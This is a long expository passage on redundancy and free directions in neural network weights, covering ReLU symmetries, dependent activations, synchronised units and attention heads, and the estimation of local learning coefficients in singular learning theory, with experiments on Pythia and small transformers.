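The two networks compute the same function, but one has a unit that is on when u is above 3, and the other has a unit that is on when u is below 3. An investigator might describe these units as detecting opposite things. Reordering and rescaling preserve the set of inputs that turn each unit on, but the extra symmetries of a particular network can change it.

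*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) reports that the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) accounts for all the redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture. The same paper shows that no list of single-layer rules can account for every symmetry of ReLU networks, because some of these symmetries span at least three layers.

### How common the extra freedom is before training

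Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which deep ReLU networks gain extra freedom. First, a unit may always be off. Second, two units in adjacent layers may never be on together, so the weight between them has no effect. Third, a later unit may be off on all the inputs where a distinction made earlier in the network would have changed its output, as in the example with u. Fourth, a layer's activations may occupy only part of their space, so the next layer's weights can vary in some directions without changing what that layer computes.

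To see how often this happens, they drew 5,000 sets of random weights for each of several architectures and estimated the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the function. Its maximum is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because rescaling each hidden unit always gives one direction that leaves the function unchanged. A network whose functional dimension is below this maximum has extra freedom beyond rescaling.

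| Width of input and hidden layers | Share at the maximum, depth 4 | Share at the maximum, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The method can underestimate the functional dimension but not overestimate it, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. The benefit of width also depends on the input dimension. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the input dimension at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share at the maximum fell slightly.

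Permanently dead units explain only some of these results. At width 5, a unit beyond the first layer has five incoming weights and a bias, and the chance that all six are negative is 1 in 64. A depth-4 network has ten such units, so about 15 per cent of these networks would have at least one unit dead for this reason, but up to 75 per cent of them fell short of the maximum.

In some architectures the estimates clustered at values about one width apart. Grigsby and colleagues could not explain this spacing by dead units, because they expected each one to lower the estimate by twice the width. But in these networks a unit in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight, so a dead unit there would lower the estimate by the width plus one, which would fit the observed spacing.

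None of these networks had any training, so extra freedom in a trained network is not by itself evidence of something learned.

### Extra freedom without a removable unit

Some deep ReLU networks have only the usual symmetries, reordering and rescaling. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that this is possible in networks whose layers never get wider, if the comparison is restricted to typical weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) removed that restriction and extended the result to every architecture with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has a whole region of weight space where the usual symmetries are the only ones. The proof first rules out cancellations like the one in Ramakrishnan's counterexample.

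The same paper shows that many of these architectures also have regions where every unit is necessary but the weights have extra freedom. Suppose two units in the last hidden layer are on for every input. Together they contribute a linear map VW, where W holds their incoming weights and biases and V their outgoing weights. For any invertible two-by-two matrix M close to the identity, replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged and keeps both units on. M has four entries, two of which correspond to rescaling, so there are two extra free directions.

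Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to show that neither unit can be removed. Keeping two units always on takes two dimensions away from the set of functions the network can compute, while removing any unit takes away at least three. Most of the functions that the network can compute with the always-on pair therefore cannot be computed by any smaller network of the same depth.

The extra freedom in this case shows that two units jointly perform one linear operation. They pass on two independent signals, so one unit could not replace both, but neither signal belongs to a particular unit.

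### Freedom that exists only on the data

So far, two networks counted as equivalent only if they agreed on every possible input. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on a limited region of inputs determines a ReLU network's weights, up to reordering and rescaling. If two networks agree only on a finite dataset, their weights can generally differ in more ways.

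Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures that leave weights free on the training data. They start from the weight gradient, which measures how each output responds to a small change in each weight. Let f_j be the activations of one layer, with an extra activation that is always 1 so that biases count as ordinary weights. Unit i of the next layer receives pᵢ = Σ_j W_ij·f_j, and the network's outputs are y_k. The weight W_ij affects the outputs only through pᵢ, so the chain rule gives

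∂y_k/∂W_ij = (∂y_k/∂pᵢ) · f_j.

The first factor is an entry of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to the layer's inputs pᵢ. The second is the activation that the weight multiplies.

This product determines the curvature of the behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original ones. At the original weights, the curvature in a direction v is

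vᵀHv = (2/N) Σ_x Σ_k [Σ_ij v_ij · (∂y_k/∂pᵢ) · f_j]²,

where x runs over the N training examples. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the curvature vanishes exactly when the change has no first-order effect on any output for any example. This can happen because the activations are linearly dependent, because the Jacobian entries are, or because of a relation between the two.

The formula also shows that the two kinds of silent unit train differently. If a unit is off on every example, its activation is zero, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient. Its incoming weights receive none either, because small changes to them don't affect the output. Training can't revive the unit unless earlier layers change its inputs or weight decay changes its incoming weights. A unit whose outgoing weights are zero still has a non-zero activation, so those weights can receive a gradient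 and training can put the unit to use.

#### Dependent activations

Suppose the third unit in a layer always equals the sum of the first two on the training data, so f₃ = f₁ + f₂. For any unit in the next layer, we can then add any number t to its weights on f₁ and f₂ and subtract t from its weight on f₃ without changing its input on that data. We can choose a different t for each unit in the next layer, so if there are five of them, this one relation creates five free directions.

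If the activations f_j(x) satisfy Σ_j c_j·f_j(x) = 0 for every training example, we can add any multiple of the list c to each next-layer unit's incoming weights without changing that unit's input on those examples. One linear dependence thus adds as many free directions as the next layer has units. In GPT-2 small, 768 activations feed into the 3,072 hidden units of each MLP layer, so one dependence among those activations adds 3,072 free directions.

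Dead, constant and duplicate units are special cases of linear dependence. A dead unit has f_j = 0, a constant unit is a multiple of the activation that is always 1, and a duplicate is a multiple of another unit. This is where the m in three rows of the earlier table comes from. A dependence can also involve hundreds of units, no two of which are similar. In each case the layer represents fewer independent variables than it has units.

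#### Dependent Jacobians

A layer can also produce variables that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose two units are on for every training example and the next layer uses only their sum. We can then add any list of numbers to the first unit's incoming weights and subtract it from the second's without changing that sum, as long as both units stay on. This gives one free direction for each incoming weight, including the bias.

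In general, one linear dependence among the columns of the Jacobian gives as many directions of zero curvature as the layer has incoming activations. Moving the parameters along these directions may still change what the network computes, because the Jacobian describes only first-order effects and larger changes can have higher-order effects.

The loss can be flat to second order along a direction that still changes the network's output. For example, a gated MLP unit multiplies SiLU(g), which is close to g/2 when g is small, by a value u. If all the weights that produce g and u are zero, changing either set alone has no effect, because the other factor is still zero. But if both g and u grow in proportion to a step size t, the unit's output grows like t² and the behavioural loss like t⁴. The directions that come from dependent activations are completely free, because the next layer's inputs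 stay exactly the same however far the weights move along them.

#### Synchronised units

Synchronised units are ReLU units that switch on and off on exactly the same inputs, in this case the training examples. Suppose unit P computes ReLU(x₁), unit Q computes ReLU(x₂), and the output is P + 3Q. If x₁ and x₂ have the same sign in every training example, P and Q are synchronised. We can then replace P with ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which switches on for the same examples, and lower Q's outgoing weight from 3 to 2. When both units are on, the output is

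(x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂ = x₁ + 3x₂,

as before. When both are off, it is zero.

Mixing a block of k synchronised units multiplies their incoming weights by an invertible k-by-k matrix C and their outgoing weights by its inverse. Bushnaq and colleagues require the entries of C to be non-negative, which guarantees that the units still switch on and off together. On a finite dataset, small negative entries also work unless some unit is exactly at its switching point. C has k² entries, so the block has k² free directions if its incoming weights are linearly independent. The k diagonal entries give the usual rescalings.

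If two units in a layer of four ReLU units are synchronised and each of the others has its own on-off pattern, the blocks have sizes 2, 1 and 1. This gives 2² + 1² + 1² = 6 free directions, compared with 4 from rescaling alone. If all four units were synchronised, there would be 4² = 16.

Grillo and Montúfar's always-on pair is a block of two units that stay synchronised on every input. The extra freedom doesn't mean that a unit is removable, because P and Q carry different signals. But they pass those signals on for the same inputs, so the layer performs fewer distinct operations than it has units. If every unit in a layer is always on, the layer is just a linear map between its neighbours. Bushnaq and colleagues note that such a layer adds nothing to the effective parameter count, which is roughly the number of weight directions that matter.

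The counts from different sources can overlap. Exact duplicates, for instance, are synchronised and also have dependent activations, so adding k² to the earlier count would include some directions twice.

#### Attention heads with the same pattern

Attention heads have an analogue of synchronised units. If two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern A on the training data, their combined output is

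AX(W_V1·W_O1 + W_V2·W_O2).

If we place the two value matrices side by side and stack the two output matrices, the pair acts like one head of twice the dimension. Any invertible matrix can then mix the value channels of both heads, as long as we apply its inverse to the stacked output matrices. The mixing matrix can have negative entries because there is no activation function between the value and output matrices.

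Two attention heads of dimension d that share the same attention pattern have (2d)² = 4d² free directions in their value and output weights, compared with 2d² for two heads with different patterns. When d is 64, these numbers are 16,384 and 8,192.

Redundant attention heads complicate attempts to assign a role to each head. Suppose two redundant heads together copy a word's meaning and its grammatical number to a later token. One version of the weights could put the meaning in the first head and the number in the second, while another could spread both across the two heads. Both versions would give identical outputs on the training data, but the results of ablating one head would depend on the version, so it is more natural to study the pair.

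### When the redundancy is only approximate

Real networks rarely satisfy these conditions exactly. Activations almost always vary a little in every direction, and two units that usually switch together may differ on a few examples. Many language models don't use ReLU. GELU, the function in GPT-2, is −0.0000014 at an input of −5, so a GELU unit with strongly negative inputs is nearly, but not completely, dead. SiLU is further from zero, at −0.033 for the same input.

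Whether an approximate dependence counts as redundancy therefore depends on how much change in behaviour a researcher will ignore. For activations, we can estimate this change by first rotating a layer's coordinates to line up with the principal components of its activations, which we leave uncentred so that a constant activation counts. If the root-mean-square activation along one component is s, changing a weight on that component by Δ changes the next unit's input by about Δs and raises the behavioural loss by roughly Δ²s², times a factor that depends on later layers.

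With that factor set to 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, a weight on a component with s = 1 can change by only 0.01. The weight can change by 1 if s = 0.01, and by 100 if s = 0.0001. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest ignoring components whose size is below the square root of the tolerance, which is 0.01 here. Each ignored component lowers the effective parameter count by the number of units in the next layer.

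Similarly, if two synchronised units differ only on a few examples, or only where their inputs are small, mixing them raises the loss in proportion to their average squared mismatch. These directions are flat but not exactly free, so the number of them counted depends on the chosen tolerance.

### What happens on other inputs

Weights that are free on the training data may affect the output on other inputs. Suppose the synchronised units P and Q receive x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3, a combination absent from the data. The original network outputs 1, but in the mixed version both units are off, so the output is 0.

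Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay makes this less of a problem for dependent activations. In the example with f₃ = f₁ + f₂, incoming weights of (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2) give the same result on the training data. Their sums of squares are 18 and 6, so weight decay favours the second set, which has the smallest sum of any equivalent choice. If a new input breaks the relation between the activations, the first set responds to the deviation but the second does not, because (1, 1, 2) is at right angles to the unused direction (1, 1, −1).

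Ignoring the deviation is useful if it is noise, but harmful if the training data lacked an important case. For example, if the earlier two-unit network were trained further only on inputs of 4 or more, where unit B is off, nothing would oppose the decay of B's weights. B's contribution at x = 3 would eventually disappear, and the output there would fall from 14 to 12 even with unit A unchanged.

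When two attention heads have the same pattern, weight decay leaves much of the ambiguity about their roles. It favours value and output matrices of balanced size, but a rotation that mixes the two heads' channels doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay doesn't favour a version in which each head has a separate role. To tell which head carries a particular signal, a researcher would need inputs on which the two attention patterns differ.

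## How can the free directions of a trained network be counted?

The counts above all started from a known structure, such as a dead unit or two heads with the same attention pattern. Nobody has a list of such structures for a newly trained network, so a researcher has to use the loss itself to count the free directions. The obvious tool is the Hessian of the loss. If a network has N weights and its Hessian has rank R, the loss has zero curvature in N − R independent directions. N − R is the number of free directions if the loss stays exactly constant along these directions and rises quadratically in the others.

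This count can be too high, because directions of zero curvature aren't always free. Two earlier examples were the loss w⁴ and a gated MLP unit whose gate and value weights are all zero but whose outgoing weights are not. In both, the loss rises with the fourth power of the step.

Two directions can also be free separately but not together. Suppose a unit with no activation function has incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, and should output 0 when its input is 1. Its squared error is u²v², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the zero-loss settings are the two axes of the (u, v) plane. At the origin, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The Hessian is zero there, which suggests two free directions, but a short way along either axis it has rank 1, which suggests only one.

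### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a measure that handles all these cases, adapting a quantity that the statistician Sumio Watanabe had defined for whole models. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

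The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, contributes only a slowly changing logarithmic factor. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the permitted loss falls, so many nearby settings are almost as good as the trained one.

The table gives the volumes for four simple losses, with every weight between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Shape of the low-loss region | V(ε) for small ε | λ | Hessian rank at zero |
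|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | Wider interval | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (u + v)² | Diagonal strip | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | Cross | 2ε^(1/2) · (2 + log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 0 |

A quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to λ and a free direction contributes nothing, so 2λ can be read as an effective number of weights. The loss (u + v)² has two weights but depends only on their sum, so 2λ is 1. A quartic direction counts as half a weight.

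For the cross, v can range up to √ε/|u| on either side of zero at a given u, and adding up these ranges over all u produces the logarithm. The count 2λ is again 1. The centre of the cross has more room around it than a point on an arm, but only by the logarithmic factor, so its two free directions don't count as two free weights.

When the terms of a sum involve separate variables, their coefficients add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4. When such terms are multiplied, λ is the smallest of their coefficients, so w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. For more complicated losses, a theorem of Hironaka (1964) guarantees a change of variables that turns the loss into products. If the loss becomes a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the change of variables multiplies volumes by powers u_j^(h_j), then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₂ = t·w₁ gives w₁²(1 + t²), with volumes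 multiplied by w₁. Here h and k are both 1, so λ is 1, which matches the sum 1/2 + 1/2 for two quadratic directions. Finding the right substitution for a real network is usually intractable.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of the weights leaves λ unchanged. Near the minimum, such a change can stretch volumes only by factors between two fixed constants, which don't affect the exponent. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to make a minimum arbitrarily sharp therefore doesn't change λ.

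A low coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a simple algorithm. In an example by Lau and colleagues, a model with one weight w computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 for the identity and 1/16 for the lookup table. It measures how precise this model's weight has to be to compute each function, so the identity could have the lower coefficient in another model.

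### What singular learning theory predicts

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every weight setting and multiplies each one by exp(−nL) after n examples, where L is the average loss on them. The total probability near a minimum w* is then roughly exp(−nL(w*)) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the quantity that the theory calls the free energy:

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n.

Regions with low free energy have most of the probability. If two minima have the same loss and coefficients of 10 and 12, then after a million examples the region around the first is about 10¹² times as probable. If the losses differ, the more probable region can change with the amount of data. Suppose the second minimum has a coefficient higher by 10 but a loss lower by 0.01. At 1,000 examples, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 and the higher coefficient raises it by 69, so the region around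 the first minimum is more probable. At 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the increase is 92, so the region around the second is more probable. The theory also predicts that the expected error of Bayesian learning on new data exceeds the best possible by about λ/n.

Ordinary training follows noisy gradients from one starting point instead of updating a probability over all weight settings, and it may never reach the region that Bayesian learning would prefer. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient's role in what a model tends to learn has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, though they suspect that it extends to gradient training. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the theory to identify which low-loss region is preferable, and rely on experiments to find when training moves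 between regions.

Some experiments are consistent with the theory. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimated coefficients and better test accuracy, even among networks whose training loss had reached zero. The true coefficients of these networks are unknown, so only the relative values of the estimates are meaningful.

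### Adapting the coefficient to a particular network

Bushnaq and colleagues define the coefficient with the behavioural loss because the training loss can stay constant while a network's outputs change. Suppose the right answer is 10 on each of two examples, and a weight w gives outputs of 10 + cos w and 10 + sin w. The average squared error is 1/2 for every w, so under the training loss the weight appears to be completely free and its coefficient is 0. But the outputs change from 11 and 10 at w = 0 to 10 and 11 at w = π/2.

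The behavioural loss registers this change. For a network with trained weights θ* it is

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ_x |f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)|²,

where the sum runs over the n training examples. In the example it equals 1 − cos w, or about w²/2 for small w, so the coefficient is 1/2. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another.

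The theory applies at a minimum of the loss, but researchers often stop training before the training loss reaches one. The behavioural loss avoids this problem because it always has a minimum, of zero, at the trained weights.

Another problem is that λ describes the limit in which ε goes to zero, so only exact degeneracy counts. Real networks contain noise that no one wants to interpret. In some networks trained on modular addition, for instance, ablating certain parts improves the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore stop at a chosen tolerance and use the slope of the volume there:

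λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε.

The effective parameter count is twice this slope for the behavioural loss, N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε).

Their illustration is a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The low-loss region is the interval from −w to w with c²w² + w⁴ = ε, and differentiating gives

λ(ε) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²).

This is close to 1/2 when w is much smaller than c, and close to 1/4 when w is much larger. The two terms of the loss are equal at w = c, where ε is 2c⁴ and λ is exactly 1/3. For c = 0.1 the values are:

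| Tolerance ε | Half-width of the interval | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00995 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The crossover therefore occurs at a tolerance of order c⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues give c^(1/4), which looks like a typo. For c = 0.1, that would put the crossover at a tolerance of 0.56, but the quartic term already dominates at 0.01.

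How to choose ε is an open problem. One suggestion from the same paper is to train several networks from different random starts and use the variation between them as the tolerance. The proof that λ is unaffected by smooth changes of the weights depends on taking the limit as ε goes to zero, so it doesn't apply when the tolerance is finite.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) takes a related approach but estimates the volume V(ε) instead of its slope. The method needs only a few samples and can use the KL divergence from the trained network as the loss.

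### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The usual estimator obtains λ from an average loss, because measuring volume with a grid of points is infeasible in a billion dimensions. Suppose we draw weight settings at random near the trained ones, with probability proportional to exp(−τL), so that a larger τ concentrates the draws at lower loss. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then the density of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the average excess loss over the draws is λ/τ. Multiplying by τ gives λ. For the loss w², for example, the draws follow a normal distribution with an average w² of 1/(2τ), so λ = 1/2.

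Lau and colleagues write τ as nβ, where n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss over the draws − loss at w*).

They multiply the probability by exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2) to keep the draws near the trained weights w*. A larger localisation strength γ keeps the draws closer.

They generate the draws by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which looks like training with added noise. Each step is

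w ← w − (η/2) · [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η · ξ,

where η is the step size, the gradient comes from a small batch of data, and ξ is fresh random noise. The gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to w*, and the noise spreads them out. The researcher runs this chain until the loss stops rising, discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest.

Watanabe's theory gives β = 1/log n, so nβ is about 72,000 for a million examples. The other settings come from experience. Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out soon enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step makes the chain unstable. The chain can also reach weights with lower loss than the trained ones, which may make the estimate negative. Increasing γ helps, but a very large γ overwhelms the gradient, so the draws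 carry little information about the loss.

#### A soft count of the directions that matter

If the loss is exactly quadratic, we can calculate the estimator's target without sampling. Let μᵢ be the curvatures along the Hessian's principal directions and let r² = 1/γ. In direction i the draws have variance 1/(τμᵢ + 1/r²), so their average loss in that direction is half of μᵢ times this variance. Multiplying by τ and adding up the directions gives

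λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that λ̂ is half of MacKay's 1992 "effective number of well-determined parameters". A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²), half if it equals that value, and hardly at all if it is far below. With three directions of curvature 100, 1 and 0.01, the count 2λ̂ is 1.50 when τr² = 1 and 2.49 when τr² = 100. It approaches 3, the rank of the Hessian, only as τr² grows without limit.

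The settings therefore help to define the quantity being estimated, much as the tolerance ε does. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) makes this point about localisation after varying its radius on the loss u²v². At small radii the estimates varied irregularly because the pull towards the starting point, the step size and incomplete exploration interacted. The paper recommends stating the radius and checking whether a result holds over a range of radii.

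Finite settings can also bring back the rescaling problem. The single ReLU unit with loss (ab − 1)² had a curvature of 4 at one pair of weights and 200.02 at an equivalent pair. With τr² = 0.1, the formula gives counts of 0.29 and 0.95, although the true value of 2λ is 1 for both. Ji and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring each change relative to the typical size of the entries in the same weight matrix. This corrects for rescaling a whole matrix, but not for rescaling its units by different factors.

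### Checks against known values

The main test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices with no activation functions in between. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but the loss landscapes of these networks are highly degenerate. The smallest example, with two layers of width one, has the loss u²v². Aoyagi (2024) derived a formula for the learning coefficients of deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed the values given by the formula.

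This success has no full theoretical explanation. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that the standard guarantees for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with more than one layer its gradient grows faster than that limit. They compared five samplers on deep linear networks, and a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight recovered the known coefficients best.

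For networks with non-linear units, exact values are rarer. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer in which each unit squares its input. With d inputs, K hidden units, p outputs and no biases, a typical solution has

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2,

provided that the network isn't too wide and meets a technical condition. For d = 14, K = 10 and p = 7 there are 210 weights and 2λ is 200. The missing ten are the free directions from rescaling, one for each hidden unit.

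Redundant units lower the coefficient further. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) proves an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer at some of the singular points that such units create. The bound on 2λ counts the necessary weights in full, then adds items that each use up part of a budget set by the redundant units' incoming weights. The outgoing weights of those units limit how many items can be added. Items that use the least of the budget are added first, and fractions of an item are allowed.

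Suppose four tanh units with one input, one output and no biases have to compute the zero function, and all eight weights are zero. The output is Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx), and its expansion in powers of x has coefficients proportional to Σ aᵢbᵢ, Σ aᵢbᵢ³, Σ aᵢbᵢ⁵ and so on. Kurumadani's bound on the learning coefficient λ counts these sums in order, as long as their powers of bᵢ add up to no more than 4, the number of units. The first two sums have powers 1 and 3, which add up to 4, so 2λ is at most 2. For comparison, the Hessian at this point has rank 0, and the network has 8 weights. The bound agrees with the known coefficients for networks with one input, but with two or more inputs the true value can be lower.

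### Compressibility in language models

No one knows the true coefficients of large language models, so estimates of them can only be tested indirectly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025) compared estimated coefficients with how coarsely they could round a model's weights. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training.

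Storing d weights on a grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell has to fit into the low-loss region, then h^d can be at most about ε^λ, so each weight needs roughly

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits. A model with a higher coefficient should need a finer grid.

For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the required fineness rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98, although they left some checkpoints out of the fits. The curves had similar shapes at other limits on the loss increase.

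Other forms of compression gave less regular results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, less compressible models again tended to have higher coefficients, but the relationship flattened late in the largest model's training. Removing attention heads at random produced loss curves that were too uneven to compare.

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the required fineness against the training step gives similar curves. Any other quantity that rose smoothly over the same checkpoints might fit nearly as well. A harder test would compare models that are at the same stage of training but differ in how compressible they are.

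The absolute values don't match the theory either. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of parameters. With a λ of 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight. The constants the formula omits must therefore matter far more than λ at this tolerance, so the experiment can only test the trend.

The sampler's settings may explain why the estimates were so low. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 because the theoretical temperature did not give stable results. These settings make τr² equal to 0.1 in the quadratic formula, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half of its full amount. They list the low values and the sensitivity to settings among the method's main problems, and compare coefficients only between checkpoints of the same model.

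### Draws that no longer compute the same function

An estimate can describe the trained network only if the draws stay close enough to it. Ji and colleagues checked this in Pythia-1B while comparing such estimates with a bracket-matching circuit. They ran 48 SGLD chains on the full model and on five of its components, at four points in training. A chain passed if its final weights left the model's predictions nearly unchanged (a KL divergence of at most 0.02, with similar limits on loss and accuracy) and no weight matrix had moved by more than half the typical size of its entries.

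With standard settings, none of the 48 chains passed. Most of the movement came from the noise, which over 160 steps of size 0.00001 shifts each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight. The gradient term trained the model on the bracket strings. The average loss fell below its starting value, and the estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 combinations of component and checkpoint, although a true coefficient can't be negative.

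Raising γ from 100 to a million, with much smaller steps, kept all 48 chains inside the limits. But the pull towards the trained weights then far outweighed the gradient, so the draws reflected that pull and almost nothing about the loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning the chain can't solve the problem, and that the researcher has to restrict the draws to the region directly. These results don't necessarily apply to the compressibility study, which used a different sampler and settings.

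Ji and colleagues used the KL divergence from the trained model as the loss, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. The Hessian of this loss is the Fisher information matrix, and they estimated its spectrum of curvatures for all 144 attention heads and MLP layers at 154 checkpoints. Inside the permitted region, the fourth-order correction to the quadratic formula was typically about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. Quartic directions and crosses show that Hessian rank can miscount free directions in principle, but at this scale, for single components on one task, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate.

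The curvatures gave no definite count because they were spread over a continuous range, with no gap between large and small values. As τr² rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the count grew roughly as (τr²)^0.6, so lowering the curvature threshold a hundredfold raised the count about 16-fold.

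## Do these counts single out the parts that do a particular job?

A single count for a whole network can't show which parts hold the constrained weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore defined versions of the coefficient for individual components. They fix every weight outside one component at its trained value, let the component's weights vary, and measure how fast the volume of low-loss settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls. If an attention head has a refined coefficient of 10, halving the permitted loss divides that volume by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They can also compute the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the full training data.

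Unit B of the two-unit network, which contributes 2·ReLU(−x + 4), illustrates both refinements. If we fix A's weights and use only inputs between 1 and 3, B's contribution is the straight line −2x + 8. The data determine the line's slope and intercept, but rescaling leaves one of B's three weights free, so its coefficient is 2/2 = 1. If every input is above 5, B is off and its coefficient is 0. A low value can therefore mean that a part does something simple or that it isn't used on the chosen data.

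### How attention heads diverge during training

Wang and colleagues studied a small transformer with eight attention heads in each of its two layers and no MLPs. They trained it to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. They then sorted its 16 heads into types by what they did at the end of training. Two heads attend to the previous token and one to the current token. Two are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. The other eleven are "multigram" heads, which help predict common phrases, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

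The heads' refined coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues clustered the curves automatically, the clusters matched the types of head. In the second layer, the induction and bracket-matching heads ended with low coefficients, and the heads that had memorised more phrases ended with higher ones. This fits the idea that the coefficient measures how much information a head's weights need to contain, since a copying rule takes less information than a long list of phrases.

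To check the heads' roles, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average, ran the model on 100,000 samples of training text and collected the 1,000 predictions whose loss rose most. A program sorted these predictions by pattern, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. For one head in the second layer, 98 per cent of the predictions involved closing a bracket, a quotation mark or something similar. The match between curves and types therefore links a geometric measure to what the heads do. However, the evidence comes mainly from 16 heads in one small model, and the researchers say they could not have clustered the heads confidently without the whole training history.

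They plotted the curves against five stages of training that Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found in the same kind of model. The stage boundaries are the points where the whole model's coefficient levels off or changes direction. The model learns which token tends to follow which in the first stage and longer phrases in the second. The previous-token heads form in the third stage and the induction heads in the fourth, and the model converges in the fifth. These transitions can be hard to see in the training loss. The coefficient fell during the third stage, so learning doesn't always make a network's weights more constrained.

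At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient when measured on the full training data, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, and ablating it most harmed the model's predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

The refined coefficients also led the researchers to a circuit they had not known about, and an intervention confirmed it. To measure how much each head contributed to patterns simple enough for a single layer, they computed its coefficient using the outputs of a one-layer transformer as data. From the third stage on, this coefficient fell in the first layer's multigram heads, although ablation suggested that these heads were still predicting phrases. The researchers guessed that the heads had begun to pass information to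 the second layer. They tested this by replacing the heads' outputs only where the bracket-matching head reads them. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

### Responses to a small change in the data

A refined coefficient summarises a head's behaviour over a whole dataset. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for single predictions, called a susceptibility. It measures how a head's sampled loss would change if the data contained slightly more examples of a token y following a context x.

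The calculation uses random draws of weights near the trained ones, as the estimator of the learning coefficient does. If L is the average loss on all the data and ℓ is the loss on the one prediction, the susceptibility of a head is

χ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w)],

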